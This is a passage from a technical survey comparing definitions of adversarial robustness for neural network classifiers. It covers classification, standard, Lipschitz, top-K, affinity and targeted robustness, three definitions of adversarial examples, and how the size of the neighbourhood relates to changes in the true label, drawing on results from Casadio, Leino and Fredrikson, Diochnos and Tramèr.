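Casadio and colleagues tested these conditions on two datasets of greyscale images, each with ten classes. Fashion-MNIST contains 28 × 28 pixel pictures of clothing. The other dataset was a reduced version of GTSRB, a collection of German traffic sign photographs, with images of 48 × 48 pixels. For each dataset they trained four networks, each with a single hidden layer of 30 units. They trained the baseline normally and the other three with an added penalty for violating strong classification robustness, standard robustness and Lipschitz robustness respectively.

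They then ran the verifier Marabou on 200 test images per dataset. All distances were L∞, with ε = 0.1, δ = 10 and L = 10. The table shows the percentage of images at which each condition held. For classification robustness, the network had to give the true label throughout the ball.

| Dataset and condition | Baseline | Strong classification training | Standard training | Lipschitz training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
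| Fashion-MNIST, classification | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 34.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, standard | 0.5 | 1.0 | 65.8 | 100.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Lipschitz | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GTSRB, classification | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| GTSRB, standard | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.0 | 97.0 |
| GTSRB, Lipschitz | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The Fashion-MNIST network with Lipschitz training is robust at 34%, 100% or 0% of the images, depending on which outputs count as the same response. The images and neighbourhoods are the same in all three cases.

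Much of this spread comes from the values of δ and L. The networks had no softmax layer, because Marabou couldn't handle one, and their outputs were raw scores limited to between −100 and 100. With a δ of 10, the leading score can fall by 10 while another rises by 10, which can erase a lead of 20. A network can therefore pass the standard test for every image and still change its answer for most of them.

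The Lipschitz test was much stricter. With ε = 0.1 and L = 10, it implies standard robustness with δ = 1, a tenth of the change that the standard test allowed. It also covers arbitrarily small changes to the image, over which each score is almost always a linear function of the pixels. By the dual-norm formula for linear classifiers, the absolute slopes of each score over all 784 pixels must then add up to at most 10, an average of about 0.013 per pixel. The image fails if this sum exceeds 10 for any of the ten scores. Casadio and colleagues also conclude that Lipschitz robustness was not yet feasible for solvers such as Marabou, so the zeros may partly reflect the solver's limits.

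Training for strong classification robustness barely helped. The increase from 1.5% to 2.0% on Fashion-MNIST is a difference of one image. The missing softmax may explain this. If the threshold of 0.52 applied to raw scores, a score could exceed it without being the highest, so the proof that η above 0.5 preserves the predicted class would not apply.

Casadio and colleagues recommend training for a stronger condition than the one to be verified. Their results for standard robustness support this. Lipschitz training, which targets a stronger condition, raised standard robustness from 65.8% to 100% on Fashion-MNIST and from 24% to 97% on GTSRB. In slightly larger networks with 100 hidden units, it reduced ordinary accuracy on Fashion-MNIST only from 88.2% to 86.6%.

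Casadio and colleagues also recommend avoiding both classification conditions where possible. If two images with different labels have overlapping neighbourhoods, no classifier can satisfy either condition at both images. This objection is serious for data with many borderline cases, but dropping these conditions removes any guarantee about the predicted class, which for many classifiers is the only output anyone uses. Classification robustness is also the easiest condition to interpret, because it needs no second parameter. Casadio and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to explain what it means for output probabilities to move at most twice as far as the pixels.

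### Later comparisons

Wurm compared how hard the conditions are to check. For ReLU networks and the L∞ norm, classification, standard and Lipschitz robustness are all co-NP-complete. This means a violation has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, but no known algorithm decides every case quickly. In this worst-case sense, the stronger condition is no harder to verify.

Wurm's proofs also show how to convert one condition into another. A tool that checks only predicted classes can check standard robustness if it is given a larger network that outputs each difference gᵢ(x′) − gᵢ(x), its negative, and the constant δ. The constant is the highest output throughout the ball exactly when no score changes by more than δ.

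Verification tools can also limit which definition of robustness is checked. In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) trained a controller for a small drone modelled on a gliding seed. The controller outputs one number, the position of the drone's centre of mass, so there is no predicted class to preserve. They trained it for Lipschitz robustness, but they could not include the input distance in the condition they gave the verifier Marabou, so they verified a version of standard robustness instead.

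For a chosen constant L*, this version allowed the output to change by L*/ε. Lipschitz robustness with the same constant limits the change to L*ε, which is a million times smaller at ε = 0.001. At that radius, the choice of δ, the maximum allowed change in output, affected verification far more than training did. With δ = 0.01, verification succeeded at 17.0% of the training points for an ordinary network and 23.9% for the robustly trained one. With δ = 0.1, the figures were 98.5% and 99.7%.

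Researchers still use standard robustness for classifiers too. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) uses it as its example of a property to train for.

### Accepting a set of classes

Classification robustness treats every change of class as a failure. Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Relaxing Local Robustness*, wanted a condition that permits some changes, in the way that top-k accuracy counts an answer as correct if the true label is among the k highest scores. Let F_k(x) be the set of the k classes with the highest logits. The obvious candidate is top-k robustness:

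> for every x′ in N(x), F_k(x′) = F_k(x).

Top-k robustness with k = 1 is ordinary local robustness. A larger k does not make the property weaker, because a network can be top-1 robust at an input without being top-2 robust. Suppose classes A, B and C have logits of 5, 3 and 2.8, and each logit can move by up to 0.5 within the neighbourhood. A never falls below 4.5 and neither B nor C rises above 3.5, so the predicted class is always A. But B can fall to 2.5 while C rises to 3.3, which changes the top two from {A, B} to {A, C}.

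Leino and Fredrikson therefore let k vary. A network is relaxed top-K robust at x if

> for some k ≤ K, every x′ in N(x) satisfies F_k(x′) = F_k(x).

This is a relaxation because an input that passes with k = 1 passes for every K. Some inputs that fail with k = 1 also pass. Suppose classes A, B and C have logits of 5, 4.6 and 2. B can overtake A, but neither can fall below 4.1 and C can't rise above 2.5, so the top two classes are always A and B. K has to be smaller than the number of classes, because the set of all classes never changes and every input would pass.

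The definition printed in the paper lets k depend on x′, but the paper's proof establishes the stronger version above, which uses one k for the whole neighbourhood. Suppose the classifier ranks the classes A, B, C at x, then A, C, B at one nearby input and B, A, C at another. The top-1 set {A} is unchanged at the first nearby input and the top-2 set {A, B} is unchanged at the second, so the printed definition holds with K = 2. The stronger version fails because neither set is unchanged at both inputs.

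Affinity robustness restricts which classes may appear together. The analyst lists the acceptable groups, called affinity sets, in a collection 𝒮. A network is affinity robust at x if

> for some k and some S in 𝒮, F_k(x) ⊆ S and every x′ in N(x) satisfies F_k(x′) = F_k(x).

If every affinity set contains a single class, this is ordinary local robustness. If 𝒮 contains every set of K classes, it is relaxed top-K robustness.

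To certify these conditions, Leino and Fredrikson compute an upper bound K_ji on how much the difference f_j − f_i can change per unit of L2 distance. A set is certified as safe if f_j(x) − f_i(x) > εK_ji for every class j inside it and every class i outside it. In the example with logits of 5, 3 and 2.8, each difference can change by up to 1 within distance ε. The set {A} is certified because A leads B by 2, but {A, B} fails because B leads C by only 0.2. If no acceptable set can be certified, the network abstains.

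They trained a separate network for each condition on CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and EuroSAT, a collection of 64 × 64 satellite images showing ten types of land use. The radius was 0.141 in L2 distance. An image counts towards certified accuracy if the largest set the proof covers contains the true label. Accuracy on unaltered images is scored just as leniently, so for relaxed top-3 robustness it is ordinary top-3 accuracy.

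| Dataset | Condition | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | Local robustness | 86.2% | 74.9% |
| EuroSAT | Relaxed top-3 | 98.7% | 90.8% |
| EuroSAT | Affinity: highway, river | 91.7% | 79.8% |
| EuroSAT | Affinity: highway, river, crops | 93.0% | 81.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Local robustness | 47.3% | 28.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Relaxed top-5 | 70.6% | 36.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Affinity: superclasses | 52.0% | 32.3% |
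| TinyImageNet | Local robustness | 34.6% | 22.4% |
| TinyImageNet | Relaxed top-5 | 53.7% | 27.7% |

Certified accuracy rises in every case, but part of the increase comes from counting more answers as correct. On CIFAR-100, allowing five classes raises accuracy on unaltered images by 23.3 percentage points and certified accuracy by only 7.9. Some evidence suggests that the relaxed training itself also helps. Of the CIFAR-100 images that the ordinary network could not certify, the relaxed network certified 5% for a single class. Other images may have lost their single-class certificate, however, so there may be no net gain.

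On EuroSAT, the ordinary network could not certify 39% of the highway images, but the relaxed top-3 network certified 72% of these. Many of the certified sets of classes make sense, such as "highway" with "annual crop" for a road through a field. On CIFAR-100, whose classes form 20 superclasses of five, 78% of the certified sets fell within one superclass, even though the training didn't use the superclasses.

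### Excluding only certain wrong classes

Targeted robustness starts from the errors that must not happen. *DeepSafe* (2017) introduced it as a guarantee that a network assigns no input in a region to a given target label. In the notation of Huang and colleagues, a network is robust against class j if

> for every x′ in N(x), there is a class l with f_l(x′) > f_j(x′).

Robustness against a class j allows the predicted class to change as long as it never becomes j. Robustness against every class except the predicted one is ordinary local robustness, apart from the treatment of ties. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) makes the same distinction between safety from one class and safety from all other classes. Each other class has its own radius, the distance to the nearest input that receives that label, and the ordinary robustness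 radius is the smallest of these.

Targeted robustness can hold where the relaxed conditions fail. In the table, each logit can again move independently by up to 0.5.

| Logits of A, B and C | {A} is safe | {A, B} is safe | C never wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 2.8 | yes | no | yes |
| 5, 4.6, 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 5, 4.6, 3.9 | no | no | yes |

Classes A, B and C have logits of 5, 4.6 and 3.9. Within the neighbourhood, C can overtake B but can't reach A, whose logit never falls below 4.5. The prediction is therefore always A or B, yet neither {A} nor {A, B} is a stable top-k set. Relaxed top-2 robustness is too strict here for someone who only needs to rule out C.

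The DeepSafe researchers applied the idea to the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system, which advises hard left, left, clear of conflict, right or hard right. They accepted a change of one step in either direction. Leino and Fredrikson expressed this by making each pair of neighbouring advisories an affinity set. They trained their own network on artificial data labelled with a public ACAS Xu network, and reached a certified accuracy of 74.9% at an L2 radius of 0.01. Their method certifies a batch of inputs in milliseconds. DeepSafe's formal verification took an average of 7.6 hours per certified input and reached the 12-hour time limit on another 16% of the inputs, although it was also searching for the largest safe radius.

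### When grouping classes is justified

Leino and Fredrikson give two reasons for tolerating a change of class. Sometimes both labels are correct, as when a satellite image shows a highway and a field but the dataset allows only one label. At other times the mistake is understandable, as when a network mistakes a leopard for a jaguar. Only the first reason holds for every use of the classifier, because how much an understandable mistake matters depends on what someone does with the answer. For example, rivers and highways can look alike in a 64 × 64 image, but confusing them would still make a flood map wrong.

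Visual similarity and a shared category are both poor guides to how harmful it is to confuse two classes. Huang and colleagues show a network that confuses benign and malignant tumours after an imperceptible change, and another that confuses red and green traffic lights after a change to one pixel, though either pair would fit naturally into a single group. In CIFAR-100, bicycles and buses belong to the same superclass, although a self-driving car should treat them very differently. Some confusions between neighbouring ACAS Xu advisories are also more harmful than others. For example, "left" is an instruction to turn, whereas the neighbouring "clear of conflict" means the aircraft can carry on.

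The harm from an error can also depend on its direction. Classifying a malignant tumour as benign may delay treatment, whereas the opposite error usually leads to further tests. An affinity set containing both classes permits both errors. Targeted robustness can exclude just one, by requiring that the network never outputs "benign" in the neighbourhood of an image it classifies as malignant.

What the user sees also matters. If the system reports the whole certified set, a doctor who reads "benign or malignant" knows that the result is inconclusive. If it reports only the class with the highest score, an attacker may be able to choose which of the two the doctor sees, and the image still counts towards certified accuracy.

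Leino and Fredrikson chose the highway and river groups after seeing where the ordinary network struggled. This is a sensible way to study the network, but it treats the network's weaknesses as acceptable. In a safety requirement, the groups should be based on the consequences of each error and chosen before anyone tests the network.

If two classes always lead to the same action, such as annual and permanent crops on a map that shows only farmland, the analyst can merge them and require the prediction to stay in the merged class. This is targeted robustness against every class outside the group, so the input with logits of 5, 4.6 and 3.9 passes if A and B are merged. Merging works only for groups that don't overlap. The EuroSAT affinity sets each combine one class with "highway" and "river", so merging them would put all ten classes into one.

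## Comparing with the prediction or with the true label

A test of classification robustness compares the classifier's prediction at each neighbour x′ with a reference class, which can be the classifier's prediction at x, the true label of x, or the true label of x′. Depending on this choice, a perfect classifier can fail a test that a classifier that always predicts the same class passes.

### Three definitions of an adversarial example

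Let h(x) be the predicted class and O(x) the true label according to the labelling oracle. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in the literature by the label they compare with h(x′):

| Definition | x′ is an adversarial example if | Also called |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ O(x) | constant-in-the-ball |
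| Error region | h(x′) ≠ O(x′) | exact-in-the-ball |

Each definition gives a risk, the probability that a randomly drawn input has an adversarial example within distance ε:

> risk = Pr[some x′ with dist(x, x′) ≤ ε is an adversarial example for x].

*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) uses the "in-the-ball" names. A classifier has no constant-in-the-ball risk at x if it answers O(x) throughout the ball, and no exact-in-the-ball risk if it agrees with the oracle at every point of the ball, even where the true label changes. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, instead call a classifier "robust" at x if its prediction never changes in the ball, and "astute" if that prediction is also the correct label of x. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, still uses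 the three-way division and warns that confusing the definitions leads to claims that only seem to contradict each other.

The corrupted-instance definition combines stability with correctness. Li and colleagues show that its risk is the ordinary error rate plus the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. The prediction-change risk is never larger than this, because if h(x′) differs from h(x), at least one of the two differs from O(x), and both x and x′ are in the ball. The error-region risk can be smaller or larger than the other two.

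### A threshold example

Suppose inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, the true label is "low" below 0.5 and "high" at 0.5 and above, and the radius is 0.1. The table gives the risks of three classifiers.

| Classifier | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, switches at 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Switches at 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Always answers "low" | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

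The perfect classifier's answer changes within the ball around every input between 0.4 and 0.6, so its risk is 0.2 under the first two definitions. Its error-region risk is zero because it is never wrong.

The classifier that always outputs "low" never changes its prediction, so its prediction-change risk is zero. It is wrong about every input above 0.5, so its corrupted-instance risk is 0.5. Inputs from 0.4 to 0.5 also have neighbours that are truly high but classified as "low", which raises the error-region risk to 0.6.

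The classifier that switches at 0.55 is wrong only between 0.5 and 0.55, but every input from 0.4 to 0.65 is within 0.1 of such an error. Its prediction-change risk and corrupted-instance risk are both 0.2, the same as for the perfect classifier and every other classifier with a threshold from 0.4 to 0.6. One therefore cannot identify the correct threshold from either risk.

The error-region risk does identify it, but the risk jumps suddenly. A classifier that switches at 0.501 is wrong about 0.1% of inputs and has an error-region risk of 0.201. With many features, a small set of errors can be close to an even larger share of the inputs. Diochnos and colleagues studied inputs made of n random bits and measured distance by the number of bits changed. For any classifier with an error rate of 1%, changing about 1.17√n bits is enough to reach an error from half of all inputs. With 10,000 bits,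 that is 117 changes. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) proved similar results for a broader family of distributions in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*. Neither result covers the distribution of natural images.

### When the definitions agree

The three definitions give the same verdict at x under two assumptions, which Diochnos and colleagues call initial correctness and truth proximity:

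> initial correctness: h(x) = O(x)
>
> truth proximity: O(x′) = O(x) for every x′ in the ball.

When initial correctness holds, the prediction-change and corrupted-instance conditions are identical because both compare h(x′) with the same label. When truth proximity holds, the corrupted-instance and error-region conditions are identical for the same reason.

Suppose a network misclassifies an image x of a 7 as a 1. If it also classifies every nearby image as a 1, it is robust at x under the prediction-change definition but not under the other two. If it correctly classifies a nearby image x′ as a 7, the prediction-change definition counts x′ as an adversarial example. Mu and Lim (2025) raise this problem in *Get Global Guarantees* and call x′ adversarial only if the prediction at x is correct. A misclassified input then has no adversarial examples, but they still don't count it as robust.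 *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) also doesn't count a misclassified input as robust, because it treats a change of zero as adversarial when the prediction at x is wrong.

If truth proximity fails, the corrupted-instance test can count a correct prediction as an error. For example, the perfect threshold classifier has a corrupted-instance risk of 0.2 only because the true label changes near 0.5. The test also misses invariance-based adversarial examples, such as the altered 3 that people read as a 5 but classifiers still label as a 3.

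One remedy is to tighten the definition of an adversarial example. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) argues that a change to the true label should not count as adversarial, and that counting it creates the illusion of a conflict between robustness and accuracy. According to Diochnos and colleagues, the stricter definition requires h(x′) to differ from both O(x) and O(x′). The perfect threshold classifier then has no risk, as it should, but the risk of the classifier that always answers "low" falls from 0.6 to 0.5 because the definition ignores its errors on high neighbours of low inputs. The stricter definition therefore no longer penalises correct changes of answer, but it misses every invariance-based adversarial example.

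Truth proximity also determines whether training for robustness and training for accuracy have the same goal. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) proves that if the true label is constant on every neighbourhood, the two objectives share a best classifier when data is unlimited. Without that condition, their best classifiers can differ. In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) point out the paradox that in that case the true label probabilities are not optimal under the usual robust error. They propose comparing the predicted probabilities at x′ with the true probabilities at x′, which extends the error-region idea from single labels to probabilities.

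### Rules that require a list of features

Diochnos and colleagues tested how much the definitions differ on monotone conjunctions, which are rules that output 1 if every feature on a list is present and 0 otherwise. The inputs are random strings of n bits, one per feature. The robustness of a learned rule is the average number of bits an attacker has to change to produce an adversarial example.

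Suppose the learned rule requires a features and the true rule requires b. Diochnos and colleagues proved the following values and bounds:

| Definition | Robustness of the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Prediction change | exactly a/2 + 2^(−a) |
| Corrupted instance | between a/4 and a + 1/2 |
| Error region, if the rules differ | between min(a, b)/16 and min(a, b) + 1 |
| Error region, if the rules are identical | infinite |

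The first two values depend on the length of the learned rule, while the error-region value depends on the shorter of the learned and true rules. The gap is therefore largest when the learned rule is much longer than the true one.

The FIND-S algorithm often does this. It starts with a rule that requires all the features and removes a feature whenever a training example with the answer 1 lacks it. Diochnos and colleagues ran it with 100 features and 7,232 training examples, 500 times for each of 30 lengths of the true rule. If the true rule requires 20 features, only about one random input in a million satisfies it. The training data then almost never contains an example with the answer 1, so the learned rule still requires all 100 features.

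This rule is extremely accurate because the right answer is almost always 0. A typical input lacks about 50 of the 100 features, and an attacker has to add all the missing ones to change the prediction to 1. The prediction-change and corrupted-instance values are therefore both about 50. But the input lacks only about 10 of the 20 features that matter. Adding those 10 makes the correct answer 1 while the learned rule still outputs 0, so the error-region value is about 10. Using either of the other definitions would overestimate the number of changes needed to cause an error by a factor of about five.

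When the true rule had at most eight features, FIND-S learned it exactly. The error-region robustness is then infinite, since no change can produce a mistake. But the prediction-change robustness for eight features is only about 4, which makes a perfect rule look much more fragile than the wrong rule with 100 features.

The definitions don't always differ this much. A second algorithm, which learns rules of at most eight features, gave nearly equal values under all three when the true rule had between 20 and 99 features. The learned rule was then shorter than the true rule, so its length determined all three values.

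### What happens as the ball grows

In the doctoral thesis *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, Gourdeau (2023) compares the best possible classifiers under the constant-in-the-ball and exact-in-the-ball definitions. When the ball covers the whole input space, a constant classifier minimises the constant-in-the-ball risk, while the true function minimises the exact-in-the-ball risk.

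In the threshold example, for ε up to 0.5, the perfect classifier has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 2ε, while the classifier that always answers "low" has a risk of 0.5 at every radius. The constant classifier therefore has the lower risk when ε is above 0.25. The perfect classifier's exact-in-the-ball risk stays at zero, while the constant classifier's rises to 1 as ε grows.

For some problems, a constant classifier has a lower constant-in-the-ball risk than the true rule even when the attacker can change only one bit. Gourdeau shows that for a monotone conjunction requiring k features, the true rule has a risk of (k + 1)/2^k, because the attacker can change its answer whenever all k features are present or exactly one is missing. A classifier that always answers 0 has a risk of only 1/2^k. With three features, the risks are 50% and 12.5% respectively. For the parity function, which indicates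 whether the number of ones in a string is odd, the true function has a risk of 100%, because changing any bit that it counts changes the correct answer.

Truth proximity also can't hold everywhere in a connected input space with more than one class. In the threshold example, if the label had to stay the same within 0.1 of every input, 0 would share its label with 0.1, 0.1 with 0.2, and so on up to 1, so 0 and 1 would have the same label. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) makes the general argument. Assuming truth proximity is reasonable only if the inputs that occur in practice leave gaps between the classes.

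Yang and colleagues looked for such gaps in four image datasets by measuring the L∞ distance from each training image to the nearest one with a different label. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet covers a subset of ImageNet's classes. The table leaves out a few duplicate or very noisy images from these two datasets.

| Dataset | Attack radius | Smallest distance between classes |
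|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

In each dataset the distance is more than twice the attack radius, so balls around images of different classes don't overlap. A classifier can then be correct throughout every ball by choosing the class of the nearest training image. If x′ is within ε of x and every image of another class is more than 2ε from x, then all of those images are more than ε from x′ by the triangle inequality, so the nearest training image has the same label as x.

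This is good evidence that the corrupted-instance definition does not force a conflict with accuracy on these training images. It is much weaker evidence for truth proximity, because the measurement covers only images in the dataset. Even if the nearest 5 in the dataset is far from a particular 3, a 5 outside the dataset could be much closer.

### Choosing the reference label

The prediction-change definition needs no labels, so a system can check it for each input it receives in use. Suppose an attacker changes the prediction by altering x to x′, at a distance of at most ε. The system receives only x′, but x lies in the ball of radius ε around x′, so a complete check of that ball will find two different predictions, and the system can decline to answer. This works only if the check is a proof and the neighbourhood is symmetric, which a ball is but the dimming neighbourhood is not. The system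 will also decline to answer for some unaltered inputs near its decision boundary.

Such a check doesn't detect errors that were there before the attack. In *Just Avoid Robust Inaccuracy*, Merkli and colleagues (2022) call stable but wrong predictions "robust inaccuracy". They trained networks to be stable only on inputs the networks classified correctly. When a prediction was unstable, the network abstained and the input went to another model. On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ radius of 1/255, this raised the robust accuracy of an existing network from 26.2% to 87.8% and its ordinary accuracy from 97.8% to 98.0%. Robust accuracy was measured using attacks, so these results don't prove that no adversarial examples remain.

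Stability is sometimes the goal in itself. If changing only an applicant's gender changes a lender's decision, that is unfair whichever decision was right.

The corrupted-instance definition suits labelled test sets because it needs only one label per test image, however many altered versions the analyst tries. It remains the usual choice for measuring robust accuracy. For example, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) counts a CIFAR image as robustly classified if the network labels it correctly and strong attacks find no L∞ change of up to 8/255 that makes the network mislabel it. Anyone can compute robust accuracy from the public labels, but it measures real errors only to the extent that truth proximity holds.

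Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition as the default, and treat the other two as ways to estimate its risk when the true label of x′ is unknown. This is sensible if the aim is to avoid mistakes about x′. But sometimes the correct answer depends on the object behind the image, which noise can't change. If noise makes a scan of a malignant tumour look benign, the patient still has a malignant tumour. If an oracle labels the altered scan by its appearance, the error-region definition would count the answer "benign" as correct, whereas the corrupted-instance definition would rightly count it as an error.

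The error-region definition is easy to apply to artificial problems such as monotone conjunctions, where the true rule is known. For photographs, it depends on human labellers. In *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (2020), labellers first checked that the original image showed the intended class. They then decided whether the altered image showed that class or something else, was unclear, or had no meaning. Labellers can confirm that a particular x′ is an error, but they can't label every image in a ball. To prove that a ball contains no errors, an analyst must assume truth proximity or establish it separately, and then prove that the classifier returns O(x) throughout the ball.

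## How large the neighbourhood should be

A neighbourhood with too small a radius leaves out harmless changes that should not change the classifier's answer. If the radius is too large, the neighbourhood includes inputs with a different true label, and a classifier that keeps its answer gets those inputs wrong. For some inputs, every radius has at least one of these problems.

### The smallest change that alters the true label

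For an input x with a true label, Tramèr and colleagues define ε*(x) as the size of the smallest change that gives x a different true class:

> ε*(x) = min ‖δ‖ over all δ for which O(x + δ) is neither O(x) nor the garbage class.

The robustness radius is the distance at which the classifier's answer changes, and ε*(x) is the distance at which the correct answer changes. Merely making a digit unreadable doesn't count towards ε*(x), because no other digit becomes the correct answer.

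An invariance-based adversarial example for a correctly classified input x is an input x* within distance ε that has a different true class (again excluding the garbage class) but gets the same prediction as x. If ε is at least ε*(x), the ball of radius ε around x contains an input with a different true class. A classifier that is correct at x and robust throughout the ball must misclassify that input, so a proof of robustness at such a radius also proves that the classifier makes a mistake.

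Choosing a radius below ε*(x) avoids this problem but can leave out harmless changes. Suppose an input has two features between 0 and 1. The true label is "high" if the first feature is at least 0.6 and "low" otherwise. The second feature is background brightness, which doesn't affect the label. At x = (0.5, 0.5), ε*(x) is 0.1 in L∞. Brightening the background to 0.9 is harmless, but it is a change of 0.4, so a radius below 0.1 excludes it.

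With a radius of 0.09, a classifier that wrongly answers "high" whenever the background is brighter than 0.8 would pass the test. With a radius of 0.4, the test would catch this error, but it would also require the answer "low" at (0.6, 0.5), where the correct answer is "high". No radius avoids both faults, because every radius below 0.4 leaves out the harmless change and every radius of 0.1 or more includes an input with a different label. Radii from 0.1 to just below 0.4 have both faults.

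The same conflict arises at any input where some harmless change is at least as large as ε*(x). A weighted norm with a much larger tolerance for the background would resolve it here, because the harmless change affects a single known feature. In photographs, the harmless changes don't correspond to particular pixels, and by the lemma on aligned distances, constructing a distance that works for every input is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier.

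### The limit at a radius of 0.5

With pixel values from 0 to 1, the L∞ ball of radius 0.5 around every image contains the same plain grey image. A classifier that is correct throughout the ball around a photograph of a cat must label the grey image "cat", so it cannot also be correct throughout the ball around a photograph of a dog. At this radius, a classifier can therefore succeed on images from at most one class. The CIFAR-10 test set has ten equally common classes, so the highest possible robust accuracy is 10%, which a classifier can reach by always giving the same answer.

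This argument works even though the grey image has no true label. At a slightly larger radius, the true label can also change. Any pixel value between 0.4 and 0.6 is at most 0.6 away from every other value, so a ball of radius 0.6 around any image contains every image that uses only this range. Someone could use the range to draw any digit in lighter grey on darker grey, with a contrast of 51 grey levels out of 255. If people can read such a drawing, ε*(x) is at most 0.6 for every digit image x.

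The conflict starts at a smaller radius for some pairs of images, because two L∞ balls meet when their radius is half the distance between their centres. The two closest MNIST training images with different labels are 0.737 apart, so their balls meet at a radius of about 0.369. No classifier can be correct throughout both balls at a radius of 0.4, although researchers have published certificates for MNIST at that radius.

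### Digits that people relabel

Tramèr and colleagues tested how often the true label changes within radii of 0.3 and 0.4. They took 100 random MNIST test digits and compared each with training digits of other classes. To find a close match, they rotated the training digits by up to 20 degrees, shifted them by up to six pixels, sheared them by up to 20% and resized them by up to 50%. They then moved each pixel of the test digit towards the matching digit by at most ε. Some target classes gave more convincing results than others, so they limited which classes each digit could be matched with. For example, they matched a 1 only with a 7 or a 4.

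The L0 procedure was designed to remove unnecessary changes. It grouped the pixels that differed by more than 0.5 between the two digits into clusters and tried every combination of clusters. A generative network scored how well each candidate resembled the new class. Turning an 8 into a 3, for instance, required changes in only one of three clusters. Selecting clusters this way halved the number of changed pixels on average, and the successful examples changed about 26 of the 784 pixels.

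A member of the team also altered 50 test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit on the change. Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. The table shows how often at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a digit other than the original.

| Images | True label changed |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0% |
| L0, automatic | 55% |
| L∞ radius 0.3, automatic | 21% |
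| L∞ radius 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞ radius 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| L∞ radius 0.4, by hand | 88% |

These rates are minimums, because an attempt can fail even when the ball contains an input with a different label. At 0.4 the automatic method clearly missed most of the possible changes. The rates for the hand-made digits may differ so much between 0.3 and 0.4 because an editor can hide an old stroke better at the larger radius. At a radius of 0.3, a white stroke can fall to 0.7 and its black surroundings can rise to 0.3, which leaves a contrast of 0.4. At a radius of 0.4, the remaining contrast is only 0.2.

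Tramèr and colleagues then tested a 2019 network with a certified robust accuracy of 87% at a radius of 0.4. On the 100 digits altered automatically at that radius, the network gave the original label for 96% but agreed with the human labellers on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with them on 12%. The certificate is mathematically correct, but it guarantees that the network keeps the original digit's label, and people no longer saw that digit in most of the images altered by hand.

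Other robust networks had the same problem. For an L∞ radius of 0.3, the table shows each network's robust accuracy under attack and how often it agreed with people on the automatically altered digits whose label had changed. ABS classifies a digit by comparing it with a learned model of each class, and Binary-ABS first turns every pixel black or white.

| Network | Robust accuracy | Agreement with people |
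|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 33% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained at 0.3 | 92% | 0% |

The last column includes only about 21 images, so its exact percentages are uncertain. Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern in a separate experiment, in which they trained networks at radii from 0 to 0.4. As the training radius increased, the networks agreed with people less often on the altered digits.

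Even networks trained at radii below 0.1 did worse than an ordinary network, so a small training radius doesn't fully prevent invariance errors further away. This is surprising, because ordinary robustness hardly extends beyond the training radius. A network trained at 0.3 had 92% robust accuracy at that radius but only 7% at 0.4.

### How a network can be too robust and still accurate

A network that is robust at too large a radius makes mistakes, but a test set may not include any of the inputs it gets wrong. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, and Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinitely large dataset of this kind might not contain their altered digits. A network can then score well by relying on features that happen to predict the label in the dataset, such as the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. This count probably isn't much help in telling whether a digit in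 general is an 8, but in MNIST it is a fairly good predictor, and L∞ changes of 0.4 don't remove the correlation.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of this research, gives a simple example. Suppose a classifier turns every pixel below 0.5 black and every other pixel white before classifying the digit. Most MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so an L∞ change of 0.4 rarely has any effect. But if someone adds strokes with a brightness of 0.45 to a 1 so that people read it as a 4, the classifier removes the new strokes and still classifies the image as a 1.

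Tramèr and colleagues trained networks on digits that an attacker had first rotated and shifted, then changed within an L∞ ball. These networks agreed with people more often than networks trained without the rotations and shifts, but at large radii they still agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did.

Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that MNIST can be a poor choice for studying adversarial examples. They used it because it was the only image dataset on which networks were robust at sizeable radii, and they predicted that the same conflict would appear on other datasets once networks became strongly robust there. Jacobsen and colleagues add that MNIST is unusual because its pixels are almost binary and its classes are mostly well separated. The rates of 26% and 88% therefore don't apply to photographs, where the usual radii are also much smaller.

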